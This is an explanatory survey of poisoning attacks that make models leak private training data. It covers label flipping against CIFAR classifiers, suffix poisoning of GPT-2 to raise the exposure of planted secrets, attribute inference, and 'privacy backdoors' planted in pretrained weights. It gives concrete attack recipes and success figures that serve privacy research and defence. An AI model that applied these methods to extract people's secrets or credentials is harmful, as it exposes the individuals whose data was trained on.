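# Attacks that raise the exposure of memorised secrets in language models

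## Memorised secrets, exposure and the aim of the attacker

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It can also memorise individual strings from that text, including secrets such as card numbers, passwords and access keys, and someone who queries the finished model may recover them. Much of the research on such leaks takes the training data as given and measures how much an attacker can extract. In the attacks described here, the attacker first makes other people's secrets easier to extract, either by adding text to the training data or by tampering with a model that someone else will train further.

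*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) found that someone who can write to a training set can use that access to read the rest of it. Cryptography has a precedent in the padding oracle attack, where someone who can alter an encrypted message uses that ability to decrypt it. Most of the later work on machine learning uses the paper's definitions.

### Prediction, loss and memorisation

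A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on what came before. Training lowers the loss, which for a text $s$ of $k$ tokens is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

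$$\ell(f,s) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log f(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1})$$

Suppose a language model predicts a random six-digit number one digit at a time. If it can predict only that the next character is a digit, it assigns each possible digit a probability of one in ten. The loss is then $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits per digit, or 19.9 bits for the whole number. Modelling English better cannot lower this loss. If the loss on one particular number is well below the loss on comparable numbers, the model has memorised it.

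Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, showed that even a small model can memorise a secret from a single sentence in its training data. They added a sentence with a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a model with about 600,000 parameters on it. Given the sentence's opening and the first two to four digits, the model completed the rest. Memorisation of a planted number peaked at the tenth pass over the data, when the loss on unseen text was lowest, and grew no further after that, so training for too long does not explain it. They also tested ten card and social security numbers that were already in the emails of individual Enron employees, and extracted three of them from models trained on those emails.

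The same researchers found little memorisation when they planted random phrases in the training data of Google's Smart Compose, which suggests sentence endings to people writing emails. A phrase that occurred once among a billion sequences left no measurable trace. Even 10,000 copies made a phrase only about a thousand times more likely than a random alternative, far too little to extract it. A rare secret in a huge corpus may therefore be fairly safe by default, and attackers use poisoning to try to change that.

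Fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on new data, makes memorisation more likely because the datasets are small and the model often sees them several times. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies the same kind of test to fine-tuning. Its experiments vary how often a planted string occurs, where it falls in the training sequence and which other planted strings surround it. The last of these is relevant to poisoning because, if the surrounding strings can change how firmly the model memorises a secret, an attacker who supplies some of them can influence that memorisation.

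### Secrets in real training data

Real secrets end up in training data. In June 2026 the security company Truffle Security published a scan of every public dataset on Hugging Face, the site where most open training data for AI is shared. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reported 221,303 distinct credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. They included 8,557 keys to Google cloud accounts, 8,594 database logins and 318 Docker Hub tokens that would let a thief replace software that other people install.

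In one case, somebody pasted code containing a lending company's Amazon cloud key into a chatbot. The exchange ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and about 18 copies of it followed. Model developers fine-tune on such collections, and anyone who talks to the chatbot, including an attacker, can contribute to them.

Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) followed in September with a scan of The Stack v3, a snapshot of public code built to train language models. The scan found the 543,699 working credentials in about 1.1 million places. Each credential therefore appeared about twice on average, and repetition makes a model more likely to memorise a string.

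The scans show that people who assemble training data fail to filter out large numbers of secrets, even when anyone can check their work. Private fine-tuning data, the real target of the attacks, gets no such outside check. The scans do not show that any particular model trained on any particular key, and anyone who wants a key from a public dataset can download the dataset without attacking a model.

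### Exposure

To compare attacks, researchers need a measure of how close an attacker has come to a secret. Carlini and colleagues plant a canary, a random secret in a fixed format, and rank every value it could have had from most to least likely under the trained model. The exposure of the true value, in bits, is

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of possible values}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the true value})$$

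For a six-digit secret there are a million possible values, and the ceiling is $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$ bits.

| Rank of the true value | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 |
| 230 | 12.1 |
| 9,018 | 6.8 |
| 500,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 |

Tramèr and colleagues needed a median of 9,018 guesses (the secret's rank) to find a secret without poisoning, and 230 with their strongest poisoning. Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses, so this 39-fold reduction is a gain of 5.3 bits. If an attacker learns nothing from the model, the secret's rank is random, which gives a median exposure of 1 bit and a mean of about 1.4 bits, the baseline for reported averages.

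The meaning of an exposure score also depends on how many values the secret could take. An exposure of 20 bits fully reveals a six-digit code, but for a string of 16 random digits it leaves nearly ten billion candidates ranked at or above the true one. Nobody ranks every value in a space that large. Carlini and colleagues instead fit a smooth curve to a sample of scores and extrapolate, so a published estimate can slightly exceed the theoretical maximum.

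A model may not print a secret even when the secret's exposure is high. In one test, a planted nine-digit number ranked first out of a billion, yet the model gave 0 as the most likely first digit and the number began with 2. A user who simply let the model write would have missed the number, but an attacker who could see the model's probabilities would have found it by searching through them. In tests on secrets with about $2^{30}$ possible values, such a search always succeeded when exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31.

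*Secrets Everywhere* (2026) still uses the same formula for models that predict people's movements, and says the measure has influenced how companies audit production systems.

### Calibration, or why 123456 misleads

Ranking values by the target model's own probability is flawed because common numbers crowd the top of the list. Any model trained on ordinary text will assign a higher probability to 123456 or 000000 than to 418463, whether or not 418463 is somebody's secret. The ranking should therefore account for how likely each value would have been if the model had not memorised it.

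For that the attacker trains shadow models on similar data without the secret. If $f$ is the target model, $g_1,\dots,g_N$ are the shadow models, $p$ is the prefix (the text that comes directly before the secret) and $c$ is a candidate value, the calibrated score is

$$\text{score}(c) = \log f(p+c) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log g_i(p+c)$$

Invented figures make the effect visible. The table gives log-probabilities in base 2, so a less negative number means a likelier value.

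| Candidate | Target model | Mean of shadow models | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123456 | −11 | −11 | 0 |
| 418463 (the secret) | −17 | −21 | +4 |
| 730952 | −21 | −21 | 0 |

Without calibration, 123456 easily ranks first. Subtracting the shadow models' scores makes the secret stand out, because it is the only value to which the target model assigns a higher probability than the shadow models do. Tramèr and colleagues found that this correction alone more than doubled the average exposure in their experiments.

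The idea came from membership inference, the task of deciding whether a given example was in the training data. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) traces shadow models back to Shokri and colleagues, and still treats the likelihood-ratio attack as the benchmark. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced that attack, which trains some shadow models with the example and some without it, fits a bell curve to the losses in each group, and checks which curve better explains the target model's loss. Each example needs its own comparison because some examples are easy to fit even for a model that never saw them. Training a batch of models on each of a million candidate secrets is impractical, so the formula above uses only the "without" group.

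Training shadow models costs money and requires data similar to the target model's training data. If the target is very large, an attacker may be unable to afford even one shadow model.

### The privacy game

Tramèr and colleagues state the attacker's task as a game between an attacker and a challenger, a form borrowed from cryptography. Both sides know the general distribution of the data, the training algorithm and the "universe" of values that the target might take. Without poisoning it goes like this:

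1. The challenger draws a dataset $D$, and picks a target $z$ at random from the universe.
2. The challenger trains a model on $D$ together with $z$.
3. The attacker queries the model.
4. The attacker names a value, and wins if it is $z$.

With poisoning, the attacker moves once before training:

1. The challenger draws $D$ and picks $z$, as before.
2. The attacker, who does not know which target the challenger picked, hands over a set of poisons $D_{\text{adv}}$, training examples of the attacker's own making.
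3. The challenger trains a model on $D$, $D_{\text{adv}}$ and $z$ together.
4. The attacker queries the model.
5. The attacker names a value, and wins if it is $z$.

The choice of universe determines which attack the game describes. The game is membership inference if the universe contains only "this example" and "no example", and secret extraction if it contains every possible card number. A single guess among so many card numbers would nearly always be wrong, so the attacker ranks them all and is scored by exposure.

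Nobody inspects the poisons in this game, so it doesn't matter how odd they look. But the attacker contributes only once and cannot react as training proceeds, whereas in earlier attacks on joint training a malicious participant could keep sending new updates.

### What the attacker controls and knows

The game leaves several things open, and most of the differences between the published attacks lie there.

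Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the prefix, the text they must type to call up the secret. In the strongest version, prefix poisoning, the attacker chooses the prefix. They could do this by writing the template into which users enter their details, or by sending the victim a message just before the victim types something private. Tramèr and colleagues also study an attacker who knows the prefix but cannot change it. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) assumes the attacker knows the record's format, such as a standard form with a field for a social security number. *Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) requires only a vague idea of what the user data looks like. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) assumes the least knowledge. Its attacker knows the subject area of the fine-tuning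 data, such as mathematics, but nothing about how any record begins.

Attackers also differ in how much control they have over training. Panda and colleagues insert a few dozen harmless-looking sentences. In one of Furukawa and Oprea's settings, the attacker writes only the questions put to a chatbot, and the chatbot writes the answers that go into the training data. Al Mamun and colleagues include an attacker with more control, who can alter the training objective. They also consider federated learning, where several parties, one of them the attacker, train copies of a model on their own data and share the updates.

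Ranking candidates requires the model's probability, or equivalently its loss, for each of them, but many commercial services return only text. An attacker limited to text can only draw samples in the hope that one contains the secret. If the model gives the secret probability $P$, then $N$ samples contain it at least once with probability $1-(1-P)^N$. A thousand samples succeed 63% of the time when $P$ is one in a thousand, but only about 0.1% of the time when $P$ is one in a million, even if no other value is likelier. Such an attacker therefore needs the secret to have a high absolute probability, not just a high rank.

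Lastly, the attacker may control the base model. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) describes an attacker who alters the weights of a pretrained model and gives it away. The victim fine-tunes it on private data, and the attacker then queries the fine-tuned model or inspects its weights. The attacker inserts no poisoned text, so the game above would need a different second move. Furukawa and Oprea point out that a careful company can reduce this risk by taking its base model from a trusted source. Refusing outside contributions is harder for a company whose data comes from its users.

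### Influence, not confidence

If an attacker suspects that a secret is 418463, it does not help to insert many copies of the prefix followed by 418463 into the training data. The model will memorise the value and be equally confident in it whether or not it is the secret. Calibration does not solve this, because shadow models trained with the same poisons give the value the same high probability, and the subtraction cancels it. Tramèr and colleagues note that the copies make the attacker's task harder, because one more copy among many hardly changes the model's confidence.

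What the attacker needs is a large difference between two worlds, one where the secret was in the training data and one where it was not. That difference is the secret's influence. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) gives a definition for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. The influence of training example $i$ on an example $z$ is

$$\Pr[\text{a model trained with } i \text{ is right on } z] - \Pr[\text{a model trained without } i \text{ is right on } z]$$

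and an example counts as memorised to the extent that it influences the prediction on itself. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a cat that carries the label "chair". A model that trained on the picture can learn to answer "chair". A model that did not would never say so, and one query tells the two apart. With a correctly labelled cat the query would reveal very little, since both models would say "cat".

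The arithmetic of training supports the same conclusion. With the usual loss, the push that an example gives to the score of its correct answer is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that answer. The push is almost zero at $p = 0.9999$ and close to its maximum at $p = 0.01$, so an attacker can increase an example's influence by making the model expect something else. Considering this effect alone, an attack can increase the influence of ordinary images more than that of random digits. A model may be almost certain of an ordinary image's label without having trained on it, but it initially gives the correct random digit a probability of about 0.1, so the push is already about 90% of its maximum.

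An attacker can make a nearest-neighbour classifier's output on a target example depend entirely on whether that example was in the training data. The classifier gives an input the majority label among the $k$ training examples closest to it. Suppose $k = 3$ and the target is a picture whose correct label is "ship". The attacker inserts one copy of the picture labelled "ship", one copy labelled "truck", and a very slightly altered version also labelled "truck". If the target was in the training data, the three nearest examples are the target and the two exact copies, and "ship" wins by two to one. If it was not, the altered version takes the third place and "truck" wins. The attacker can therefore always tell from a single query whether the target was in the training data.

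Neural networks have no such exact tie to break, because training is random and every example shifts the weights a little. Finding the best poisons would mean optimising the difference between two distributions of trained models, which Tramèr and colleagues judged too daunting to attempt. They instead designed their poisons by hand, starting from the observation that outliers are the examples most vulnerable to privacy attacks. Since the attacker cannot alter the target, the poisons make it an outlier by changing the data around it so that the target looks like a mistake.

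## Label flipping against image and tabular classifiers

Tramèr and colleagues adapted their language-model attack from one against classifiers. Classifiers are the easier case because every training example has a label, so an attacker can contradict an example by label flipping, which means inserting copies of it with a wrong label.

### Tying the vote

The nearest-neighbour attack, shown above for $k = 3$, works for any odd $k$ if the attacker splits $k-1$ exact copies evenly between the correct label and one wrong label, and adds the altered copy as before. With $k = 5$ and the same picture of a ship:

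| Target in the training data? | The five nearest examples | Vote | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | the target, two copies labelled "ship", two labelled "truck" | 3 to 2 | ship |
| No | two copies labelled "ship", two labelled "truck", the altered copy labelled "truck" | 2 to 3 | truck |

The four exact copies tie the vote, and either the target or the altered copy breaks the tie. The attacker is always right if no other training example is as close to the target as the altered copy is.

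Without the poisons, some examples leak nothing. One such case is an example in the middle of a dense cluster of many more than $k$ examples, all with the same label. If it is removed, another example from the cluster, with the same label, takes its place among the nearest neighbours of any input. The classifier therefore gives the same output for every input whether or not the example was in its training data, and an attacker limited to queries can't guess which is true with better than 50% accuracy. Poisoning raises that accuracy to 100%.

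A similar argument holds for linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible gap. Only the examples at the edge of the gap, the support vectors, affect the result, and anyone who can inspect the model can read them from it. If the target is in the training data, an attacker can force it to become a support vector by placing a poison of the opposite class right next to it. The gap is then narrower than it would be without the target. This proof needs more assumptions, namely that the attacker knows the rest of the training data and that the target lies on the outer edge of its class, as nearly every example does in high dimensions. In a small experiment on 2,000 pictures of clothing, 200 mislabelled poisons raised the number of clean examples that served as support vectors from 121 to 512.

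### The CIFAR-10 experiment

The attack is simpler against neural networks. The attacker inserts several copies of the target, all with the same wrong label, and leaves out the correctly labelled copies.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They picked 250 photographs at random as targets and inserted 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 mislabelled copies of each. They then trained 128 networks, each on a random half of the photographs plus all the poisons, so that each target was in the training data of only some networks. They treated each network in turn as the target model, with the other 127 as shadow models, and used the likelihood-ratio attack to infer which targets it had trained on. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of photographs in a hundred classes.

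| | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | 7% | 59% |
| CIFAR-100: true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | 22% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10: false-positive rate when the attack finds half the members | 24% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-100: false-positive rate when the attack finds half the members | 2.5% | 0.025% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker wrongly identifies one in a thousand non-members as members. At that rate, they could correctly identify 7% of CIFAR-10 members without poisoning and 59% with eight poisons per target. A single poison multiplied the true-positive rate by 1.75.

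Eight copies are only 0.03% of the 25,000 photographs each network trained on. But all 250 attacks ran at once, so the experiment used up to 4,000 poisons in total, which lowered the networks' test accuracy from 92% to 88%. The attacks do not appear to have helped one another, since membership inference on untargeted photographs worked no better than before, and a run with only 50 targets gave similar results.

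### Why lower confidence gives the target away

One of the targets was a photograph of a ship. Without poisoning, the networks that had trained on it gave the label "ship" a probability between 99.99% and 100%. Those that had not trained on it gave between 99.98% and 100%, so an attacker could learn almost nothing. With 16 copies labelled "truck" or some other wrong class, both ranges collapsed, but not equally:

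| Wrong copies | Confidence in "ship", target in training data | Confidence in "ship", target not in training data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99–100% | 99.98–100% |
| 16 | 0.4–28.5% | 0–2.4% |

The poisoned networks nearly always misclassify the picture, but the attacker can now tell from any confidence above 2.4% that the ship was in the training data. Between 0.4% and 2.4%, the ranges still overlap, so the attacker has to guess.

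Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, reproduced the effect and proposed a simple model of it. Let $t$ be the balance of evidence about the target's label from other copies in the training data, where correct copies count as positive and wrong ones as negative. The network's score for the correct label is an increasing function $g(t)$, and adding the target itself raises $t$ by one, so the difference that gives the target away is

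$$g(t+1) - g(t)$$

If $g$ is S-shaped, correctly labelled copies move the target up to the flat top of the curve, where one more example has little effect, while mislabelled copies move it down into the steep part, where one more example has a larger effect.

In their measurements, wrong-label copies helped the attacker and correctly labelled copies worked against the attack. They scored attacks by membership advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of members from non-members. For CIFAR-10 photographs that were already vulnerable, the advantage was 0.55 without poisoning. Eight wrong-label copies raised it by 0.24. Eight correctly labelled near-duplicates cut it to 0.11, and exact copies with correct labels lowered it further. Adding correct near-duplicates to the wrong-label poisons left the advantage 0.34 below the unpoisoned level.

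The model also wrongly predicts that the advantage will shrink again once enough wrong copies drag the target past the steep part to the flat bottom. Liu and colleagues went up to 256 copies, and the gain levelled off at about 0.30 without falling. Their suggested explanation, made only after the fact, is that the average difference did begin to shrink, but the scores also varied less from one network to the next, so the two groups stayed equally easy to separate.

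In the same work, a similar attack on language models did not increase the advantage. When the researchers added passages that shared the target's opening and then continued differently, the advantage changed by 0.00 in one setting and −0.09 in the other. Text has no separate label to flip, and a different continuation contradicts the original less strongly than the label "truck" contradicts "ship".

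### The safest images lose the most

Without poisoning, membership inference mostly endangers unusual examples. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) used 20,000 networks to measure the risk to each CIFAR-10 photograph. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate was about 4% across the dataset and 99.9% for the most exposed photograph. The most exposed photographs were atypical (a boat on land), ambiguous (a bird on a car) or plainly mislabelled (people labelled "truck").

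Label flipping makes an ordinary photograph resemble an outlier. Tramèr and colleagues took the 5% of CIFAR-10 photographs on which the attack did worst without poisoning, and added four mislabelled copies of each to the training set. The true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives rose from 0.1%, which is chance, to 43%. For the 5% that were already most exposed, the attack reached 73% without poisoning, and poisoning made little difference. So typical data, which might reasonably make someone feel safe, protects them much less once an attacker targets them with poisoning.

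Researchers who test privacy defences now routinely plant mislabelled examples, because these come close to the worst case. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* flips the labels of all 500 of its canaries before training, and *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) adds 300 mislabelled photographs to CIFAR-10 as highly vulnerable members. These tests try to detect the mislabelled example itself, whereas in the poisoning attack the target keeps its correct label, which looks wrong only because of the copies around it.

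Poisoning also makes shadow models less necessary, because it evens out the differences between easy and hard photographs that calibration normally corrects. With 16 mislabelled copies of each target, the targets' scores fall on roughly the same scale, so one threshold works for all of them. Tramèr and colleagues found that, without poisoning, a global threshold did no better than chance, with a true-positive rate of 0.1% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With 16 poisons per target, the true-positive rate rose to 43%, nearly as good as the full attack, which uses 128 networks. The reduced need for shadow models may matter more than the higher success rate to an attacker who can add a few examples to a dataset but lacks the resources to train a comparable model.

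### One wrong label, used consistently

Does it matter which wrong label the attacker picks? Tramèr and colleagues compared four choices, with four copies of each target:

- a wrong label picked at random, the same for all four copies
- the wrong label that a pretrained network finds most likely
- the wrong label it finds least likely
- a different random wrong label on each copy

The first did best, and the next two did slightly worse. The last failed, and at low false-positive rates it did worse than no poisoning. Results on CIFAR-100 followed the same pattern.

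The researchers' explanation for this is that contradictory poisons train the network to spread its probability almost evenly over the classes, so one more label hardly changes its output. When the poisons all carry the same wrong label, the network becomes confident in that label and gives the correct one almost no probability, so any support for the correct label stands out. The number of labels does not explain the difference, because in both cases a member has one correct label and four wrong ones, while a non-member has only the four wrong ones.

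They also tried to improve the attack by changing the picture as well as the label, with eight poisons per target. They added random noise to the copies, or rotated and shifted them, to try to surround the target with wrong examples. In another version, they mislabelled copies that they had altered slightly to make a network recognise the ship with maximal confidence. All of these did worse than exact copies of the photograph, and the researchers left a better design as an open problem.

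The attack also works when the attacker has only a near match for the photograph, often the same object from another angle or at another scale. In a test where the attacker used the near match for both the poisons and the queries, the true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives fell by a factor of less than 1.6 with four poisons. The rate for the unpoisoned attack fell by about as much.

### When the model returns only a label

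If the ship photograph was in the training data, the model's confidence in "ship" might be, say, 10% instead of 1%. An attacker who sees only the top answer gets "truck" in both cases. *Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2023) combined label flipping with an existing label-only attack, and the true-positive rate at 1% false positives dropped to 0%.

They derive a formula for why this happens. Suppose there are $C$ classes, the attacker inserts $k$ copies with the same wrong label, and $a$ measures how strongly a single example sways the trained model. Under simplifying assumptions, chiefly that only the target and its copies affect how the model classifies the target, the probabilities that the model gets the target right are

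$$P_{\text{non-member}} = \frac{1}{a^{k} + C - 1} \qquad P_{\text{member}} = \frac{1}{a^{k-1} + 1 + (C-2)/a}$$

With ten classes and an invented value of $a = 20$, this gives:

| Wrong copies | Right if non-member | Right if member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.012% |

The ratio between the columns grows from 12 to 20 as the attacker adds copies, but the model becomes much less likely to classify a member correctly. By the fourth copy, it almost never classifies the target correctly, whether or not the target was in the training data, so the attacker learns nothing from the label.

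To avoid adding too many mislabelled copies of the target, Chaudhari and colleagues train a few shadow models without it and add copies one at a time until those models' average confidence in the correct label falls below 15%. The number needed ranges from none to several depending on the photograph, and averaged 1.4 on CIFAR-10. The attacker then queries the poisoned model on 64 slight variations of the photograph and counts how often it mislabels them. This found 22.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate, against 1.3% for the best earlier label-only attack and 8.1% for the best fixed number of copies. On Purchase-100, a table of shopping records, it found up to 45.8%. Hiding the confidence scores still helps the defender a good deal. The same researchers report that label flipping with eight copies reaches 91.4% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can see the scores.

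### Models that read the records instead of training on them

Tabular foundation models predict the label of a new record from labelled records supplied in their input, without any change to their weights. In *TabPATE*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) placed mislabelled copies of a target record among those input records. With 20 copies, the attacker identified 75.4% of members at a 1% false positive rate, averaged over five datasets. Without poisoning, the average is 9.9% in the paper's main comparison and 17.3% in its breakdown by number of copies, so the size of the gain is a little uncertain but large on either figure.

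Since no training takes place, the effect cannot depend on the details of how a network learns. Wahdany and colleagues attribute it to the model's input, which contains only the wrong label for a non-member, but both the wrong label and the correct record for a member.

The number of copies mattered here too. On a dataset of German credit applicants, the true-positive rate rose steadily from 4.7% to 99.8%. On records of blood donors, it fell from 1.1% to 0.2% with five copies and to zero with ten, then rose to 15% with twenty. Members and non-members became easier to tell apart on average at each step, but a few unusual non-members can lower the true-positive rate at the strict threshold.

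### An attacker who supplies half the data

Tramèr and colleagues also consider an attacker who wants to expose everyone else's data at once, rather than target a known example. This attacker supplies far more of the training set than the targeted attacker does. Their example is two hospitals that pool their records to train a joint model.

In the experiment, the attacker and the victim each contributed 12,500 CIFAR-10 photographs. The attacker gave ordinary photographs a single randomly chosen label, so that the victim's photographs of any other class would look mislabelled. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker could identify 16% of the victim's photographs, up from 9% without poisoning. To identify half of them, the attacker had to accept a false-positive rate of 24% without poisoning but only 3% with it. For the safest 5% of photographs, the true-positive rate rose from 0.1%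 to 3.7%, compared with 43% for the targeted attack, which needed only four copies per photograph.

Consistency again helped on both image datasets, where using a single wrong label worked better than using random wrong labels or moving every label to the next class. On CIFAR-10, it also worked better than using unrelated pictures or pure noise. On Texas100, a table of hospital records, random labels were slightly better. Capping the loss of each example at a moderate level, which weakens the targeted attack, had no effect on this one.

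Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, studied an intermediate case at the same time, in which the attacker exposes one whole class. They inserted photographs of aeroplanes with random wrong labels, numbering a tenth of the clean data. The probability that membership inference scored a random member of the class higher than a random non-member rose from 0.69 to 0.93. They argue that the network can no longer rely on the features aeroplanes have in common, because the poisons share them. It therefore has to learn details of individual photographs to classify the correctly labelled ones, and membership inference detects those details. They also built a version whose poisons have correct labels.

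Secure multiparty computation protects less in the two-hospital case than people often assume. These cryptographic protocols let several parties compute something together without showing each other their inputs, and they guarantee that nobody learns more than the final result reveals. Here the final result is the trained model, and an attacker who follows every step of the protocol can still make the model reveal more by choosing bad inputs.

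### Inferring an unknown attribute

Membership inference assumes the attacker already has the whole example. Attribute inference is closer to extracting a secret, because the attacker knows most of a record and tries to infer the missing part. If the missing attribute is yes-or-no, the secret has only two possible values.

Tramèr and colleagues used the Adult dataset, which describes 48,842 people, and trained small networks to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker knows everything about a target except their gender, and also knows which income group they belong to. Let $x^0$ and $x^1$ be the two possible versions of the record and $y$ the true income group. The attacker computes the difference in loss

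$$\ell(f(x^0), y) - \ell(f(x^1), y)$$

and uses shadow models to judge whether the result is typical of training on $x^0$ or on $x^1$. To poison the data, they insert both versions in equal numbers with the wrong income group. The network then has a high loss on the true income for either version, and the real record, which matches only one of them, visibly lowers the loss on that one.

With 16 poisons per target, the attack correctly identified 30% of the women while misclassifying 0.1% of the men as women. The best earlier attack identified 1% of the women at the same false-positive rate. To identify half the women, the poisoning attack misclassified 1.2% of the men, compared with 39% for the earlier attack. Part of that improvement may come from the shadow models, which the earlier attack did not use.

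An attacker can also guess gender without querying the model, because other columns such as occupation and marital status are strong clues to it. Without poisoning, querying the model worked less well than such guessing, so the model leaked nothing useful about gender. It did leak useful information with four or more poisons. Marital status was harder to infer. Sixteen poisons raised the true-positive rate from 4% to 18% at a 0.1% false-positive rate, but at false-positive rates above 5%, guessing from the other columns beat every attack on the model, with or without poisoning.

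## Wrong continuations after a fixed prefix: the GPT-2 experiment of 2022

Label flipping requires labelled data, and ordinary text has no labels. Tramèr and colleagues therefore treated the text that follows a passage as that passage's label. A victim's record then counts as a correctly labelled example, with the prefix corresponding to the photograph and the secret to the label "ship". An attacker can mislabel the prefix by adding text to the training data that repeats it but continues differently.

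In suffix poisoning, the attacker knows the prefix but cannot change it, and does not know the secret that follows. The attacker adds many copies of the prefix to the training data, each with the same wrong continuation, which was a run of zeros in the main experiment. A model trained on these copies learns to predict zeros after that prefix and gives every possible secret a very low probability. The victim's record is then the only training example that raises the probability of one of those secrets.

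Invented figures show what the attacker hopes for. The table gives the log-probability of the true secret after the prefix, in base 2.

| | Model trained without the secret | Model trained with the secret | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisons | −21 | −17 | 4 |
| Many copies of the prefix followed by zeros | −38 | −32 | 6 |

The poisoned model is much less likely than the clean one to write the secret, but this attacker doesn't need it to, because they compare the target model's score for each value with the scores that shadow models give it. A difference of 6 is easier to spot among a million candidates than a difference of 4.

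### Forty-five prefixes and forty-five secrets

Tramèr and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about three million tokens. They planted canaries among the articles, each consisting of a 125-token prefix (about 500 characters) followed by a random six-digit number. The set-up imitates a secret in a standard context that the attacker can know in advance. Their example is a PIN typed into a web form.

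The researchers trained 45 target models with 45 canaries each, which gave 2,025 different pairings of a prefix with a secret, and averaged the exposure over all of them. Some numbers are easier to guess than others, and some prefixes make a secret easier to memorise, so with only a few pairings the researchers could have mistaken luck for a successful attack.

They kept the secrets to six digits so that they could score and rank all million possible values after each prefix.

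### Where the bits come from

The researchers added one ability at a time, and the average exposure rose at each step. The last column shows the rank corresponding to each average, which is a million divided by 2 to the power of the exposure.

| What the attacker uses | Average exposure in bits | Corresponding rank |
|---|---|---|
| The target model's loss alone | 3.1 | 117,000 |
| Two shadow models | 7.1 | 7,300 |
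| More shadow models | 7.4 | 5,900 |
| Shadow models and 64 suffix poisons | 9.2 | 1,700 |
| Shadow models, 64 suffix poisons and a prefix of the attacker's choice | 11.4 | 370 |

An attacker who uses only the target model's loss learns less than one digit (3.3 bits) of the secret. Exposures for numbers were much higher in the original canary experiments of 2018. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to those experiments' weaker models and simpler training data, which contained very few numbers.

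Calibration gives the largest gain, 4.3 bits, and requires no poisoning. Two shadow models provide nearly all the benefit. The share of secrets the attacker finds within 100 guesses rises from 0.1% to 10%, compared with 0.01% for blind guessing.

Suffix poisoning adds another 1.8 bits of exposure, which cuts the number of guesses needed by a factor of about 3.5. Tramèr and colleagues tried between 1 and 128 copies of the prefix. The 9.2-bit figure is for 64 copies, which made up about 0.3% of the dataset, or roughly 9,000 tokens. The lower figure in the paper's abstract, "less than 0.1%", is for the attack that needs the least poisoned data.

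A gain of 1.8 bits does not require a large change in the model. At an exposure of 7.4 bits, about 0.6% of the wrong values outscore the secret by chance, and at 9.2 bits about 0.17% do. If the scores of the wrong values followed a bell curve, the secret's score would be 2.5 standard deviations above their average at 7.4 bits and 2.9 at 9.2 bits. The poisons would then have to strengthen the trace of the secret by only about a sixth, because so few values lie that far out in the tail.

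The source of that extra sixth is less clear. As explained above, the push that training gives to a random digit is close to its maximum before the attacker does anything, so lowering the model's confidence can add little to it. GPT-2 often reads several digits as one token, which leaves even less room for an increase. Tramèr and colleagues designed the attack because they reasoned that low confidence in every value would maximise the relative influence of the true one, and their measurements confirmed that the attack works. They examined the mechanism less closely for text than for photographs, where they compared the model's confidence with and without the target.

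### The same wrong continuation every time

Some evidence about the mechanism comes from the other continuations they tried. Zeros worked best:

| What follows the prefix in the poisons | Average exposure in bits |
|---|---|
| A run of zeros | 9.2 |
| Random tokens, the same in every copy | 8.5 |
| A random six-digit number, the same in every copy | 8.3 |
| No poisons | 7.4 |
| Random tokens or numbers, different in every copy | below 7.4 |

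The last row rules out the explanation that the copies helped only by making the model familiar with the prefix, so that it memorised whatever came next more firmly. The varied copies repeat the prefix just as often, but they made the secret harder to find than it was without poisoning. The wrong numbers must also have done more than rank ahead of the secret, because 64 numbers ahead of it would add only 64 guesses to an attack that already needs thousands without poisons.

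Varied wrong labels also hurt the attack on photographs, and the same explanation fits here: the victim's record leaves a clear trace only if it contradicts a single strong prediction by the model.

Tramèr and colleagues do not explain why zeros work better than a repeated random number. A run of zeros is very easy to learn, so the model may assign it high probability sooner. A wrong six-digit number may also teach the model that some six-digit number belongs after the prefix, which would weaken the attack.

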